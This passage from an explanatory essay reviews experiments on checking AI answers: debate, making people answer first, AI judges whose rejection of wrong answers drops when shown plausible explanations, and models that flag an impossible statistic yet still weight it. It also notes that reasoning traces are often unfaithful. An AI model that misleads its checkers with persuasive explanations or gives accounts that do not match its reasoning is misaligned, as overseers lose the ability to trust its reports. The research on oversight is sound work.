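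The comparison with a single AI is also uncertain. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate, with a rough 95% interval from 6 points in favour of the single AI to 24 in favour of debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate led to more accurate judgments than a single adviser for every type of judge it compared. Carro and colleagues cite mixed results from other experiments. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but didn't consistently help when they had no such advantage.

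People's confidence after a debate was a useful sign of accuracy, as 74% of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct. Combining people's votes also helped, and the groups' answers went from 43% correct before the debates to 63% afterwards. Discussion with other people added nothing, although it had helped in Trouche and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles. Someone who has solved a puzzle can show the others why she is right, but nobody in these groups could prove what American policy had been.

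Debate therefore seems to raise sensitivity, but not by much. People were still wrong about four times in ten after reading debates with up to 600 words of argument. Few people would read that much to settle an everyday question, though they might for a medical or legal decision.

### Making people answer first or wait

Most of these designs only work if the reader makes an effort. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to prompt that effort with "cognitive forcing functions", which made participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

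Lower overreliance alone doesn't show that people are better at distinguishing correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Answering before they see the AI's answer could help them do this, because they can compare the two, and if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. How much they learn from a disagreement depends on how good they are at the task.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reader's. If she is right 60% of the time, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is

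$$\frac{0.8\times 0.4}{0.8\times 0.4 + 0.2\times 0.6} \approx 0.73.$$

She should still take the AI's answer unless she can find something wrong with it. If she were also right 80% of the time, the probability that the AI was right when they disagreed would fall to 50%, and a disagreement would be a good reason to look further. Answering first is therefore most informative for people who are about as accurate as the AI, and it becomes less informative as the AI improves.

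All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helps. But answering first clearly wasn't enough, because participants who got ordinary advice still switched to wrong answers 56% of the time, with a $d'$ of only 0.26. It also wasn't enough in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, where participants decided before seeing the AI's recommendation.

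Users would probably tolerate a short disclaimer or a list of sources, because they can still see the answer immediately and skip the rest. All three of Bo and colleagues' designs made the advice seem less helpful, but the disclaimer added the least time. Making people wait or work out the answer themselves is better suited to settings where someone has a reason to accept the inconvenience. For example, a student wants to learn, and a hospital can require its doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

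### Can another AI do the checking?

People could avoid much of this effort by having a second AI check the first one's answer. The second AI doesn't get tired or bored, but a plausible explanation can mislead it too.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. For each image, question and answer, the researchers varied only the explanation. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. A plain justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a reasoning trace lowered it by 13.8. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better, lowering it by 12.5 points.

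The models also rejected fewer right answers when they saw an explanation. On average, their acceptance threshold ($c$) fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Explanations had a similar effect on people in the Theta experiment, but the shift was larger in the models. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

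Persuasive arguments misled judging models even on questions the models could have answered themselves. On a set of easy questions, which the models got right 93% of the time, a persuasive argument lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them slightly more likely to reject the answer, so an explanation had to support the particular answer to mislead them.

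The effect was much larger for models with publicly available weights, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a different set of images. A capable judge may therefore be fairly resistant to being misled by explanations, but a developer would have to test it.

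Cai and colleagues also tried the AI equivalent of answering first. Having the models solve the problem before judging the answer raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to the rate with explanations, and telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. The effects varied a lot, with the conservative instruction helping one model by 23 percentage points and making another slightly worse.

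### Fabricated statistics

A checker may also know how to find an error and still fail to use that knowledge. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, such as how many customers a company keeps. One source sometimes reported a statistic that couldn't be right. In one case, it gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400. If about 75% of customers stay, the interval should be about

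$$2\times 1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points, which is nearly 60 times as wide.

When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on a less obvious flaw in a marketing example. When the models combined the four sources into one estimate, the impossible statistics had about three quarters as much extra influence as valid ones. Sometimes a model described the interval as suspicious in its reasoning trace but still recommended giving the source significant weight.

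This resembles the way people treat AI explanations when they aren't looking for errors. Pradhan and Goley report that instructions to verify the statistics made models sceptical of valid evidence too, so that none became properly selective. But their figures show that Claude Opus 4.5 became better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones, as well as warier. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate completely, the instruction lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Opus by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such improvement, with falls of 0.15 and 0.17.

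Giving a checking model one claim at a time seems safer than asking it for an overall judgment. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method to produce their notes on doubtful claims.

Debate doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%.

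Adding more judges didn't help when they were all copies of the same model. In panels of three copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. When the panel included different models, correction was more common than giving up a right answer. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore probably ask a different company's model, and do so before showing it the first model's answer.

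### Proposals for answers that are easier to check

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose several changes to AI systems that search for information and draw conclusions with little supervision. Their proposals are mostly untested, but the experiments give some idea of which are likely to help.

Marchal and colleagues want an AI to keep an audit trail showing what evidence it used, which tools it ran and how it chose between conflicting sources. On request, it would also state what would make its conclusion no longer hold. In the drug example, it might write that its conclusion holds only if no larger trial has found harm. The reader could then search for such a trial. Stating these conditions seems one of the more promising ideas, because it draws attention to the kind of fact that an explanation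 usually leaves out. Like a well-chosen question, though, it depends on the AI being able to identify where its argument is weak.

An audit trail would be most useful if it were faithful, and Marchal and colleagues accept that current reasoning traces often aren't. They hope research into models' internal workings will eventually let auditors confirm what led to an answer. A record of an AI's searches is easier to verify, because ordinary software can log them without relying on the AI's own account.

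They also suggest visual markers for how well established a claim is, so that a finding with wide scientific support would look different from one the AI had put together from blogs. These markers would work like expressions of doubt. They could raise $d'$ with almost no effort from the reader, but only if they were accurate. Readers would also be deferring to whoever assigned them.

When two AI systems disagree, a third "verifier" agent could examine the records of both and decide between them. The results on AI judges suggest caution, because the verifier would be reading two plausible explanations. It would be more likely to decide correctly if it could look up the facts itself. Marchal and colleagues propose funding "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Readers and AI systems could check claims against these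 collections even if AI-written text became common everywhere else. Somebody would have to decide what belongs in them, and they would help little with recent events.

Marchal and colleagues recognise that more transparency can make an AI harder to use. People may ignore a long explanation, or trust the answer more just because the explanation is there. They suggest interactive explanations that start with a short answer and let readers open the evidence behind each claim. That would avoid PaperTrail's clutter, but readers would still have to decide to check, and most participants in the Theta experiment never clicked on a source.
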